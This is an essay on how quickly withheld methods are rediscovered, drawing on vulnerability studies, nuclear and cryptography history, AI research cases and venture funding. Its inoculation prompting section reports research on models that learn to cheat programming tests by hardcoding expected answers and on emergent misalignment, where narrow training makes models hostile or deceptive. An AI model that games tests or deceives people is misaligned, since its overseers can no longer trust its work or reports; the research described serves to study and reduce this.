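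For the RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) obtained rare data from a private group they call BUSBY. BUSBY looked for flaws that software makers didn't know about and built exploits, which are programs that take advantage of such flaws. The data covered 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016, about 40 per cent of which had become public by the end. For the 127 with suitable records, Ablon and Bogart estimated an average life of 6.9 years from BUSBY's discovery to public disclosure by someone else. A quarter lasted no more than about 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years.

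They tried several statistical models and preferred one with a constant rate of discovery, which the lead-time model also assumes. They found no type of flaw that reliably lasted longer than the others, though with so few cases they could easily have missed a difference.

Ablon and Bogart's best-known estimate is that outsiders discover and disclose about 5.7 per cent of a stockpile of exploits in a year. This looks too low beside their estimate that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average, which at a constant rate implies a loss of about 13 per cent a year. The two estimates use different sets of exploits. The 5.7 per cent is a median across years, from a set that includes flaws of uncertain status and others that disappeared when programmers rewrote the code. The 6.9 years covers only flaws that were clearly still secret or clearly public. The study's yearly rate is probably best taken as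 somewhere between 6 and 13 per cent.

BUSBY also bought nine exploits from outsiders. Seven became public, after just under a year and a half on average. The sample is too small to prove much, but the sellers also knew the secret, and BUSBY couldn't control whom they told. In eight other cases BUSBY disclosed the flaw itself, sometimes because it thought someone else was about to find it.

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) used public bug reports instead, counting how many of 2,679 mostly serious vulnerabilities a second party had reported independently. The rate was 12.7 per cent overall, 10.8 per cent for Chrome, 14 per cent for Firefox and 21.9 per cent for Android. It was only 3.5 per cent for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, but that was two cases out of 57, and the project kept incomplete records. Two teams found OpenSSL's Heartbleed flaw within days of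 each other after it had gone unnoticed for years, yet OpenSSL credited only one of them.

These figures replaced higher ones from the July 2017 version of the study, which covered more than 4,300 vulnerabilities and put rediscovery at 15 to 20 per cent a year, according to the news site Naked Security. Later that month, Herr and Schneier acknowledged two mistakes in *What You See Is What You Get* (2017). Some of the apparent rediscoveries in Chrome were automatic reports from Google's own testing system or repeat reports from the same person. The revised study counted a rediscovery only if it involved two different parties.

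Excluding OpenSSL, the revised rates are still about two to four times Ablon and Bogart's 5.7 per cent, mainly because the two studies looked at different people and different flaws. Herr and colleagues counted flaws that people had reported to software makers, often for a reward. Many of these people search the same popular programs with the same automated tools, so they tend to find the same flaws. BUSBY's specialists may have looked elsewhere and relied more on reading code by hand. Ease of discovery also matters. In figures from Bugcrowd, a company that organises paid bug hunting, the rediscovery rate is 16.9 per cent for the most severe flaws and 28.1 per cent for the next tier.

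Both studies also miss some rediscoveries. Ablon and Bogart could not tell when a government or criminal group had found one of BUSBY's flaws and kept it quiet. Herr and colleagues could count a second report only until the maker released a fix, because after that nobody has much reason to report the flaw again. For Chrome and Android, more than 60 per cent of the rediscoveries they counted came within a month of the first report.

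An AI company could use these studies to judge which kind of bug hunter it resembles. A company that applied a popular technique to a popular problem is more like the people hunting for rewards in Chrome, while one that followed an approach hardly anyone else takes seriously is more like BUSBY. But even BUSBY's rates may be too low for AI research, where competitors publish constantly and the field moves faster than most software changes.

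AI tools are making rediscovery easier. In May 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan reported giving OpenAI's o3 model a few thousand lines of Linux code that contained a flaw he had already found by hand. The model found it in 8 of 100 attempts. If the attempts are independent, running the model on the same code 30 times gives a 92 per cent chance of finding the flaw at least once, though someone must still pick the correct report out of many false ones. Models have improved greatly since then.

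Hints also help AI tools. In July 2025 Google announced that its Big Sleep agent had found a flaw in the database program SQLite that only attackers had known about. Google's analysts had seen signs that somebody was preparing an attack but could not identify the flaw, so they used the agent to find it.

### Szilard and the chain reaction

In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard tried to arrange for a result to be kept secret before anyone had obtained it. He had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If a neutron could split an atom and release more neutrons, these could split more atoms, and the process might release enormous energy. He applied for a British patent and later assigned it to the Admiralty to keep it secret, but he did not know which element would sustain the reaction.

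In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin discovered that neutrons could split uranium, and published the result in January. Physicists everywhere could see that the next question was whether uranium released extra neutrons when it split, and a good laboratory could find out in a few weeks. On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, suggesting that physicists consider withholding the answer because it might lead to extremely dangerous bombs.

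Two groups at Columbia University, Szilard and Walter Zinn's and Enrico Fermi's, saw the extra neutrons in early March. Both sent papers to a journal but asked it to delay publication. Joliot-Curie's team had the same result by then and published it in *Nature* on 18 March. Szilard and his friends still hoped to keep later measurements secret. Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris at the end of the month to propose this, and British physicists seemed willing to cooperate. The French team replied that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, since the American press had already heard about related experiments. On 22 April the team published an estimate of 3.5 neutrons for each split atom. Within days, two scientists in Hamburg wrote to the German military about the possibility of a new explosive.

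Several teams could answer this question within weeks of one another, so Szilard would have had almost no lead time even if everyone at Columbia had kept quiet. His plan needed every capable laboratory to agree to secrecy, so one refusal was enough to defeat it.

Physicists had more success with secrecy in 1940, after war had begun in Europe. Fermi's group measured how many neutrons graphite absorbs, and the result suggested that pure graphite could be used in a reactor. Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish it. American scientists then set up a voluntary system in which journals sent sensitive papers to a committee before printing them. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured graphite in early 1941 and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. The German project relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much secrecy contributed to this choice, because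 at least one German physicist realised that impurities had spoiled Bothe's graphite.

This secret was harder to rediscover than the one in 1939 because it depended on carefully measuring unusually pure material, and few groups could do that. But the lack of published papers was itself a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on splitting uranium, guessed the reason, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project.

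### Public-key cryptography

Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, had a more favourable start because hardly anyone else was looking for its idea. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, and delivering keys safely was expensive. In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ argued in an internal paper that sharing a secret key was unnecessary. The recipient could give everyone a key for locking messages and keep secret a different key for unlocking them. Ellis showed that this was possible in principle but had no practical way of doing it.

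GCHQ's mathematicians looked for a workable method of public-key encryption for about three years. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, who had just joined, heard about the problem and solved it in an evening. His method relied on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, while recovering them from the product is very hard. A few months later his colleague Malcolm Williamson found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line. GCHQ thought the methods were impractical on the computers of the time and kept them secret.

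Meanwhile, Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, started work on the same problem in 1974. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the general idea in November 1976, in *New Directions in Cryptography*, along with a method much like Williamson's. In April 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found essentially the same method as Cocks, which became famous as RSA, after their initials. GCHQ did not reveal its own work until December 1997.

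There is no sign that any of the Americans learned about GCHQ's work, but GCHQ still lost its lead on Ellis's idea after less than seven years, on Cocks's method after about three and a half, and on Williamson's after nearly three. For the next two decades, GCHQ's secrecy mainly hid that it had been first.

The case also shows how much a hint can help. The MIT team found its method about five months after Diffie and Hellman published the general idea, and Cocks needed only an evening once he had heard the problem. However, other mathematicians at GCHQ had known the idea for years without finding a method. Merton said such failed attempts usually disappear from the record, and these are known only because GCHQ later told the story.

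Diffie and Hellman also saw that the same idea could provide digital signatures, which let anyone check who wrote a message. GCHQ's early papers had not developed this use. GCHQ had been thinking about the cost of delivering keys to soldiers and officials, while the Americans were thinking about businesses and private citizens. The rediscovery therefore gave the public digital signatures as well as the idea GCHQ had kept secret.

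### Who is free to use a rediscovered idea?

GCHQ had no legal means of stopping the Americans, and a company that relies on trade-secret law likewise can't stop others who make the same discovery independently, as the US Supreme Court explained in *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron* in 1974. A division of Kewanee had spent 16 years and more than a million dollars learning to grow a 17-inch crystal for detecting radiation. Several employees left to form or join Bicron, which grew one within nine months. They had signed agreements not to disclose Kewanee's secrets, and a trial court ordered them not to use those secrets.

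The Supreme Court held that state trade-secret law does not conflict with federal patent law, partly because trade-secret law gives much weaker protection and "functions relatively as a sieve". The owner can act against someone who steals the secret or breaks a promise, but not against someone who discovers it independently or works it out by taking apart a product bought on the open market. The Court was not very worried that secrecy would hold back progress. It cited Merton's work on multiple discoveries to argue that somebody else would probably find the same thing fairly soon. The federal trade-secret statute of 2016 also allows independent discovery.

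A court may help an AI safety organisation against a former employee who takes a method to a competitor, but not against a competitor that found the method itself. That competitor may use the method, sell it or publish it, and publication leaves the original discoverer with no secret to protect. Rivals accused of theft will say that they did their own research. Dated notes and records of failed experiments can support this claim, while suspiciously fast progress, like Bicron's, counts against it.

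Some alignment researchers have proposed a similar rule for ideas that they tell each other in confidence. *Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models* uses the word "exfohazard" for an infohazard that does harm only by spreading widely. It mainly proposes that researchers should keep such an idea confidential even if they don't think it is dangerous. Otherwise, dangerous ideas will leak, or researchers will stop talking to anyone who doesn't share their views.

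An absolute rule would let anyone make a topic off limits by mentioning it. The post gives the example of a stranger in the street who announces that birds are a dangerous secret and must never be discussed. The rule therefore exempts people who already knew the idea or later reached it through their own research, much as a company may use a trade secret it discovered independently. If everyone follows the rule, telling someone an idea doesn't make that person more likely to spread it.

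One reader worried that the rule gave third parties too much power. If Alice described her research to someone and Bob considered it dangerous, the listener might have to obey Bob. The post's author confirmed that only the person who shared the idea could impose the restriction. The reader then suggested a clearer wording, under which people who are told an idea must not share it before the date they would have learned it anyway. Another reader gave the example of a researcher who was confident of finding an idea alone within a week, and who would therefore have to keep quiet for only a week.

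Nobody can observe this date. A researcher who has heard the answer cannot find out how long the work would have taken without it, and most people probably overestimate how close they were. In the invented example above, each rival would need four years on average, but one might be a week away and another might never succeed. The post also notes that hearing an idea can steer someone, half-consciously, towards research that leads to it again. The person would then sincerely believe that the exception applied. Similarly, members of Thomas Kwa's group at MIRI could not tell which of their thoughts had come from Nate Soares.

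Researchers could reduce this problem by writing down what they already know, and what they plan to try, before they hear a secret. A dated note would show that an idea was already theirs, but not what they would have discovered the following month. Someone who expects to make the same discovery soon may therefore prefer not to be told the secret, so that they remain free to publish whatever they find.

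## Have alignment and other AI methods been discovered twice?

In autumn 2023, two teams published the same technique for interpreting language models about a month apart. In October 2025, two other teams published the same training technique on the same day. All four teams worked in fairly open fields, so these cases show researchers converging on an idea rather than a failure to keep a secret. OpenAI's reasoning models and the 2026 dispute over the Navier–Stokes equations are closer to the situation of an organisation trying to keep its work confidential.

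### Sparse autoencoders

A language model contains many "neurons", units that each produce a number as the model processes text. Researchers would like to look at which neurons are active and work out what information the model is using. This rarely works, because one neuron can respond to many unrelated things. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* describes a neuron that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. This is probably because models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so the concepts have to overlap. Researchers call this superposition.

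A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the concepts again. It is a small second network that takes the model's internal activity, a list of numbers *x*, and rebuilds it from a large dictionary of "features", each of which is a pattern of activity. It gives feature number *i* a strength *c*ᵢ and adds the features up in those proportions to get an approximate copy, *x̂*. Training minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + α Σ|*c*ᵢ|

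where the first term is the error in the copy, the second is a penalty for using many features at once, and α sets the size of the penalty. The network therefore learns to describe each piece of activity with only a few features. Many of these match something a person can name, such as an apostrophe or a legal term.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, September 2023) applied the method to two small public models. The team came from several small research groups, including EleutherAI and Apollo Research. They tested each feature by having a language model describe it and then use the description to predict when the feature would be active. The predictions were better than for single neurons or for patterns found by older statistical methods, though the advantage nearly vanished in the model's last layer. *Towards Monosemanticity*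 (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 4 October 2023), by a team at Anthropic, reported similar success with a tiny model that had 512 neurons in the layer studied. The Anthropic team's dictionaries were up to 256 times as large as that layer.

The teams knew about each other's work and had a common starting point. In 2022 Anthropic published research on superposition, and late that year Conjecture showed that a very simple sparse autoencoder could recover known features from artificial data. Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* cited Anthropic's results as its motivation and acknowledged comments from Trenton Bricken, later the first author of Anthropic's paper. Lee Sharkey, a Conjecture researcher, moved to Apollo and co-authored Cunningham's paper. Anthropic's paper acknowledged the other group's earlier reports.

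Conjecture kept only its code private, and this doesn't seem to have delayed anyone for long. *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* reports that outsiders rebuilt the experiment from the published description, with some help from Sharkey, and put their own code online. Bricken and another researcher had also reproduced it. The underlying mathematics was much older, and Adam Coates and Andrew Ng had trained sparse autoencoders on images by 2011. Sparse autoencoders were already known to separate overlapping signals, so they were a natural thing to try once Anthropic had publicly described the problem in language models.

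### Inoculation prompting

Developers often train models on examples that teach a useful skill along with a bad habit. Suppose the solutions to a set of programming exercises cheat by writing the expected answer into the code instead of computing it. A model trained on them will learn to cheat. Inoculation prompting adds to each exercise an instruction that explicitly asks for cheating. When the model is later used without that instruction, it cheats much less than it otherwise would. This is probably because the instruction already accounts for the cheating, so training puts less pressure on the model to change how it behaves in general.

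Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, showed that this method can be selective. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training example began with an instruction to speak Spanish, the trained model answered in English but still often used capitals. The method also reduced "emergent misalignment", in which a model trained on one narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, becomes hostile or deceptive on unrelated subjects.

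Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, focused on whether the model still learned the useful skill, and found that it mostly did. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model entirely on cheating solutions, and with two of the four instructions they tried, it wrote more correct programs than before training.

Tan's group was based mainly at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research nonprofit. Wichers's group worked largely through fellowship programmes, with advice from researchers at Anthropic and Redwood Research. According to their joint announcement, *Inoculation prompting*, the groups found out about each other too late for merging the projects to make sense. They agreed to use the name Tan's group proposed and to release their papers together. Anthropic credited Tan's group with the name and described the work as concurrent. Neither group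 seems to have tried to hide the method from the other.

Wichers and colleagues mention a third concurrent project, by Ariana Azarbal and others, which applied a similar idea to reinforcement learning. Azarbal advised on Wichers's paper and Wichers co-authored Azarbal's, so the two projects were not fully independent. Counting papers can therefore make independent discovery look more common than it is.

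The original paper on emergent misalignment, which Tan co-wrote, also contained a strong public hint. Published earlier in 2025, it reported that training on insecure code did not cause broader misalignment if the training prompts asked for the code for teaching purposes. Anyone who read it and wondered why the prompt mattered was already close to discovering inoculation prompting.

The second discovery was still useful because the groups' results didn't fully agree. Tan's group mixed good and bad examples and found that a general instruction describing only the bad half worked poorly. Wichers's group tried a half-and-half mix of honest and cheating programs, attached a request to cheat to every one, and found that it worked well. In April 2026, *Conditional misalignment* reported that GPT-4.1 models trained with an inoculation prompt could still misbehave under some harmless-looking instructions.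 Tan's group had already noticed that certain prompts brought the bad behaviour back. A company that had kept the method secret would have had to find these problems itself, or might have relied on the method without noticing them.

### OpenAI's reasoning models

OpenAI did try to protect a method when it released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. This was a "reasoning model", which writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI didn't publish the training recipe, and it hid the full reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons. On 20 January 2025, 130 days later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had comparable scores. Anyone could download the model's weights, and DeepSeek also published a paper describing how it had trained the model.

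The method was simpler than many people had expected. The model writes several solutions to each maths or programming problem, chosen so that a program can check the answers. The program scores the solutions, and training makes the model more likely to write ones like those that scored above average. DeepSeek's first version, R1-Zero, learned this way without any worked examples of reasoning, and came to write longer solutions in which it checked and corrected its own steps.

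Rivals had learned from OpenAI's announcement that reinforcement learning on written-out reasoning worked at a large scale, and that results kept improving with more training and more time to reason. This continued improvement made it much easier to justify spending money on the approach. The announcement included a few samples of the reasoning, so outsiders could see what a good result looked like. But OpenAI didn't explain how it scored the model's attempts. A rival could reasonably have guessed that OpenAI used a second model to grade every step, or searched through possible steps as a chess program searches through moves. DeepSeek tried both methods and dropped them. Moonshot, another Chinese company, published a recipe about as simple as DeepSeek's in the same week.

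It is hard to tell how much the hint sped DeepSeek up. DeepSeek had published the core of its training algorithm in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, so it was already moving in this direction. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of training on answers from OpenAI's models, which DeepSeek denied doing deliberately. The hint was not enough by itself, since every company had received it. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* describes DeepSeek as extremely quick to change direction, and faster to release a reasoning model than many American companies.

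OpenAI probably had the main idea for much longer than 130 days. News reports in November 2023 described an internal project called Q*, which later reports linked to OpenAI's reasoning models. If those reports were right, the method stayed exclusive to OpenAI for nearly ten months before the company showed what it could do, and for a little over four months afterwards. We would expect this if a convincing demonstration reveals much of the secret, although a single case can't establish that.

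### How far behind are open-weight models?

The gap between closed models and models with downloadable ("open") weights gives a rough idea of how long such a lead lasts. For each open model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time from the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as well, on an index that combines many tests, to the day the open model's weights became public.

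| Open-weight model | Days behind when the weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 64 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | 175 |

The gap then grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. By 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the leading open model and was 93 days behind.

Other measurements give a longer gap. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, puts the average since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* estimated four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because a developer can train on public questions, even by accident. The gap also depends on the skill. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it at six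 to seven months for cybersecurity.

These figures measure the time from when a closed model goes on sale to when somebody releases weights, which is not the lead time of a particular method. The closed model's developer may have had the method for months before the sale, as OpenAI apparently did, and another closed company may have worked it out before the weights were released. The gap also reflects money and hardware, not just secrecy. OpenAI described GPT-3 in a detailed paper in May 2020, but Meta didn't share the weights of a model of similar size with researchers until May 2022. Still, a company whose method visibly improves a product on sale would be optimistic to plan on having it to itself for more than a few months.

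### Two proofs, three hours apart

AI systems now make some discoveries, which can bring independent discoveries much closer together in time. Two papers submitted three hours apart in July 2026 solved the same problem in quantum cryptography. The problem concerned "unclonable encryption", which uses the fact that nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. It aims to encrypt a message so that an eavesdropper can't split it into two copies that are both readable once the key is known. Earlier versions were inefficient or depended on extra assumptions, and the new papers removed both drawbacks.

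Seyoon Ragavan, a graduate student at MIT, wrote one paper, and Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai, professors at two University of California campuses, wrote the other. Hall recounts in *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* that Ragavan sent his proof to a friend, who couldn't read it immediately because he was in a meeting with Ananth, where he heard about the second proof. Neither side had known about the other, and nobody had been trying to keep the result secret for longer than it took to write up.

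The two teams had reached the same result from a shared starting point. Ragavan and Sahai had both heard the problem posed in a talk at Berkeley earlier that month, and both teams gave it to the same newly released OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. Ragavan had tried the problem by himself a couple of years earlier and failed. This time he let the model work for two hours at a time, then checked its progress and redirected it. Ananth and Sahai ran the model inside a system built at UCLA that has AI models propose and criticise solutions.

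This is a serious difficulty for the simple model of lead time, which assumes that rivals succeed independently. If they all use the same AI model, a new release can enable them all to solve the same problem in the same week. A result that stayed private for two years because it was hard to find may be rediscovered within days of an AI model's release, and the two years without a rival would have given no warning. Ananth told Hall that when someone mentions an open problem, people now first think of checking whether GPT can solve it.

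### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. There is a million-dollar prize for proving whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that the equations give it infinite speed after a finite time. The official statement of the problem includes versions with and without a smooth outside force on the fluid. The Euler equations are a simpler set that leaves out viscosity, the fluid's internal friction.

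Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked on these questions for most of a year with Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee collaborating in a personal capacity. On 15 August 2026 they obtained a blow-up for the Euler equations with an outside force. They made the result public late on 7 September, and the next day OpenAI announced a blow-up for the Navier–Stokes equations, also with an outside force.

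Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of the pair's unpublished work. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reports his reasons. Two mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had developed the approach based on an outside force, and Buckmaster knew of almost nobody else using it. When OpenAI told him on 6 September that its proof used a force, he took this as a warning sign. He had also been putting his drafts into Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, and says he got no answer when he asked whether the company's model had been trained on them. But he adds that he hasn't seen the proof, doesn't know what the model did, and isn't accusing anyone.

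OpenAI denies seeing the pair's work before they released it. Its *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains that the company heard rumours on 1 September that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, the set of famous questions that includes Navier–Stokes. OpenAI had just begun training a much stronger model, so it tried the model on all the open problems. It gave different groups of AI agents different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem, including versions with a force. Nearly 100 agents first settled a version of the Euler question in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved more agents to Navier–Stokes, and a group of roughly 10,000 solved it 88 hours after the effort began.

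OpenAI also points out that the proofs differ, and that its Euler result has no outside force while the pair's does. It says nobody accessed specific user data for the project. It couldn't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but thought this unlikely. It has since said that Buckmaster's prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the model. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, called Buckmaster's allegations false and inflammatory.

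Both sides agree that OpenAI heard about the pair's work before starting its own, but they disagree about whether it learned anything more than that the work existed. The approach was public. Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work, which OpenAI's agents could have found in the stored copy of the internet they were allowed to read. Even without a tip, OpenAI would have reached a version with a force by trying every official version of the problem. But the timing is striking, and outsiders can't inspect the training data. Buckmaster has called for an independent investigation.

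The undisputed facts alone are troubling for anyone with a secret to keep. The rumour was vague and also wrong, because the pair had solved the Euler problem with an outside force, not Navier–Stokes. OpenAI learned this only when it contacted them after finishing its own proof. The pair lost the chance to take the next step first and had to publish in a hurry. They later proved a harder result, a Navier–Stokes blow-up with no outside force, which Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, described in November.

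### Why rumours matter more now

Before AI agents, someone who heard that a famous problem had been solved would have needed to find experts, persuade them to drop their other work, and give them months to work on it. The original discoverers would usually have published by then. A company with a strong model can now start the same day. It can also follow up a much vaguer rumour, because it can try every problem the rumour might refer to instead of guessing which one was solved.

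The programmer Simon Willison (2026) estimated that OpenAI's effort cost about $15 million, based on the public prices of one of its weaker models, and suggested that merely knowing an unpublished solution exists might now prompt such spending. Suppose, for example, that an attempt costs $15 million and success is worth $100 million to the company. The attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 15 per cent. A company that puts the chance at 5 per cent won't try, but it will if a credible rumour of a solution raises its estimate to 40 per cent, even though the rumour includes nothing about the method.

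If the cost falls to $3 million, the company should try even at 5 per cent, without any rumour. Rumours therefore matter most for problems that are expensive but possible to attempt. As AI gets cheaper, a secret-keeper who prevents every rumour may still lose the lead, because rivals will routinely try whatever their models might solve. This may already have been partly true of Navier–Stokes. Scientific American had described a growing sense that the problem might soon be solved, and OpenAI had a new model to test.

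Software security provides more evidence that small hints have become valuable. Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge, noticed attempted attacks on a website about ten minutes after programmers shared a fix for discussion. Such attacks normally took a few days to appear, according to Willison. People also find the same flaws more often without a hint. Willison quotes Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel, as saying that his team received five to ten reports a day in 2026, up from two or three a week two years earlier. Every day, the team now receives reports of the same flaw from different people using different tools, which Tarreau says had never happened before.

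Alignment methods may be harder to pursue in this way than proofs or software flaws. A computer can check a proof line by line, so agents know when they have succeeded. Checking whether a training method has made a model more honest is much harder, as the later trouble with inoculation prompting shows. A method that works only on the largest models also needs expensive experiments. But agents could quickly follow up a hint about a method like inoculation prompting, which only adds a sentence to the training data and can first be tested on a small model.

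In remarks that Willison reproduced, Tao worried that researchers may now have an incentive to stop sharing promising directions with each other, which would do lasting damage to science. Less sharing would also make duplicated work more common. The two inoculation prompting groups could agree on a name and a release date because they told each other what they were doing.

### Methods that stayed exclusive

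Some methods have stayed secret for many years. By 1974, IBM researchers designing the cipher that became the US Data Encryption Standard had found a powerful way to break ciphers by comparing the encrypted versions of slightly different messages. The National Security Agency already knew the technique, and IBM agreed to keep it secret. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered it and published it in 1990, and IBM confirmed in 1994 that it had already known about the technique when they published. The secret lasted about 16 years even though two organisations knew it. Few people outside government studied ciphers in the 1970s, and both organisations had good reason to say nothing.

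It is harder to find an AI method that a company has demonstrably kept to itself for years. Training directly on user feedback may become one. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests it could give closed companies an advantage that open models can't match. That advantage would come mostly from having the users, so a rival could know exactly how the method worked and still be unable to copy it.

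The lack of examples proves little, because outsiders can't count secrets they have never heard of. Suppose, in another invented example, that companies hold 100 secret methods. Within a year, rivals find and publish 30 of them. The other 70 stay secret for longer, and their owners eventually reveal five. The public then knows of 35 secrets, 30 of which lasted less than a year, and may conclude that 86 per cent of secrets fail that quickly, when the true figure is 30 per cent. Nobody can yet say whether the newest secrets, such as the cryptographic weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic have found and are withholding, will be rediscovered within a year or stay secret for longer.

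The record is also biased in the other direction, making rediscovery look rarer than it is. A team that sees its result in somebody else's paper may drop the project and never publish its own discovery. A company that independently discovers a rival's secret may keep quiet about it for the same reasons as the rival.

A better estimate would need a complete list of secrets, including those that were kept, similar to the list of exploits the RAND researchers used to calculate survival rates. Large AI companies could make one from their own files by recording the date of each unpublished method and checking how long it took to appear in someone else's paper or product. None seems to have published such a list. Even from a total with no technical details, smaller organisations could learn far more about their likely lead time than they can from a handful of famous coincidences.

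## What must an organisation reveal to raise money?

A company that expects to lose its lead within a year has to raise money quickly, and explaining its method looks like the fastest way to convince an investor. This runs into the disclosure paradox, which the economist Kenneth Arrow described in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Buyers can't tell what a piece of information is worth to them until they have it, but a buyer who has it "has in effect acquired it without cost".

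Arrow looked at several ways round the paradox and found a weakness in each. An inventor with a firm legal right to control how others use the information could safely explain it. But the law gives only partial protection, because using information productively reveals some of it, employees change jobs, and it is hard to define the boundary between similar ideas. The inventor could also use the information privately instead of selling it, but other people may be better placed to exploit it. The hypothetical twelve-person company is in this position because it cannot afford to test its method on large models. Finally, a buyer could pay without seeing the information, based on what similar information has been worth, but an inventor with an unusually good idea would then get only an average price.

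Venture capitalists differ slightly from Arrow's buyers because, after hearing how a method works, they usually don't want to use it themselves and still need somebody to build the company. They are also paying for the founders' skill, which they can't acquire from a presentation. Disclosure is riskier when the investor also owns part of a competitor or is itself a company that builds AI.

### Why investors rarely sign non-disclosure agreements

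Most venture capitalists won't sign a non-disclosure agreement. Cooley GO, a law firm's guide for start-ups, warns that professional investors "nearly always refuse" and that founders who ask may come across as naive. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Should you require a signed NDA from a potential VC investor?*, investors see hundreds of business plans a year, and signing an agreement with one company could stop them from investing in similar ones. They also have enough money to attract lawsuits, and even a baseless claim takes up their time.

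Conflicting duties are a more serious obstacle. Venture capitalists often sit on the boards of companies they invest in, and the law requires them to act in those companies' interests. Suppose a founder tells an investor that a certain way of training models doesn't work, and the next day the investor attends a board meeting where another company is about to spend $10 million on it. A non-disclosure agreement would oblige the investor to say nothing, even though the duty to the second company would be a reason to warn it.

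Both law firms argue that founders can rely on investors' reputations instead, because an investor known for passing on secrets would stop hearing about promising companies. This argument is reasonable where people can tell that a secret has leaked, but they often can't when several groups are working on the same problem. Reputation therefore protects secrets least in crowded fields, where secrets are most likely to be valuable. For example, if one of the investor's other companies announces the same method six months later, the founders won't know whether the investor talked or the company found it independently.

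A signed agreement has the same weakness. Anton and Yao (2008), in *Attracting Skeptical Buyers*, point out that a court would have to establish who knew what and when, and whether the buyer had used the information. This is especially hard if the buyer was already developing something similar. They cite a survey of 243 corporations in which nearly half would not look at an outsider's idea unless the outsider first waived any right to confidentiality.

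Their model explains why sellers with good ideas accept such terms. A company that signs a confidentiality agreement and then doesn't buy the idea risks a lawsuit if its own research later succeeds. It may accept this risk to hear a valuable idea, but most ideas aren't valuable and it can't tell in advance which ones are. A seller with a strong idea may therefore go without an agreement to get companies to listen. Sellers with weak ideas do the same, since insisting on an agreement would drive buyers away. In this model, the seller with a strong idea then has to reveal more of it to stand out, without an agreement to protect what is revealed.

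However, both law firms think a non-disclosure agreement may be reasonable when a company depends on one highly confidential technology and the investor needs to understand it, which is true of many alignment start-ups. Agreements are also normal in larger, later deals. Carta's *Managing non-disclosure agreements in private equity and venture capital* (2026) calls signing one an essential step before investors can enter the "data room", where a company keeps the documents they want to check. But an agreement only lets the company sue if an investor breaks it. Compensation may be enough if the company is worried about lost profit, but it won't help if the company kept the method private because its spread would be dangerous.

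### What convinces investors also informs rivals

Founders who can't rely on a promise of confidentiality have to decide how much to tell investors. Sudipto Bhattacharya and Jay Ritter modelled this decision mathematically. An early summary of the model, in *Innovation and Communication* (1980), describes a company that must sell new shares to pay for a project. It can't explain the project to investors without also informing its competitors, but if it says nothing, investors will pay less for the shares than they are worth.

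The full version, Bhattacharya and Ritter (1983), concerns companies racing to develop an innovation. Each knows how good its own research is and wants investors to know too, but any evidence it could show them would directly help its rivals. Each company therefore discloses part of what it knows, and investors infer from this how much more it has. Investors can believe the evidence because disclosing it helps the company's rivals, and a company that knows little has little to disclose.

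An invented example shows the trade-off. A company needs to raise $20 million and will be worth $200 million if its method stays exclusive. If it tells investors nothing, they value it at $60 million after the investment. That valuation would be reasonable if, for instance, one in four companies with a similar story were worth $200 million and the other three about $13 million each. The investors therefore get a third of the shares for their $20 million. The founders keep two thirds of a company that is really worth $200 million, so their stake is worth about $133 million.

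If the founders explain the method, investors know what they are buying. But rivals will learn some of it, so the company is worth only $160 million. The investors take 12.5 per cent, and the founders' share is worth $140 million.

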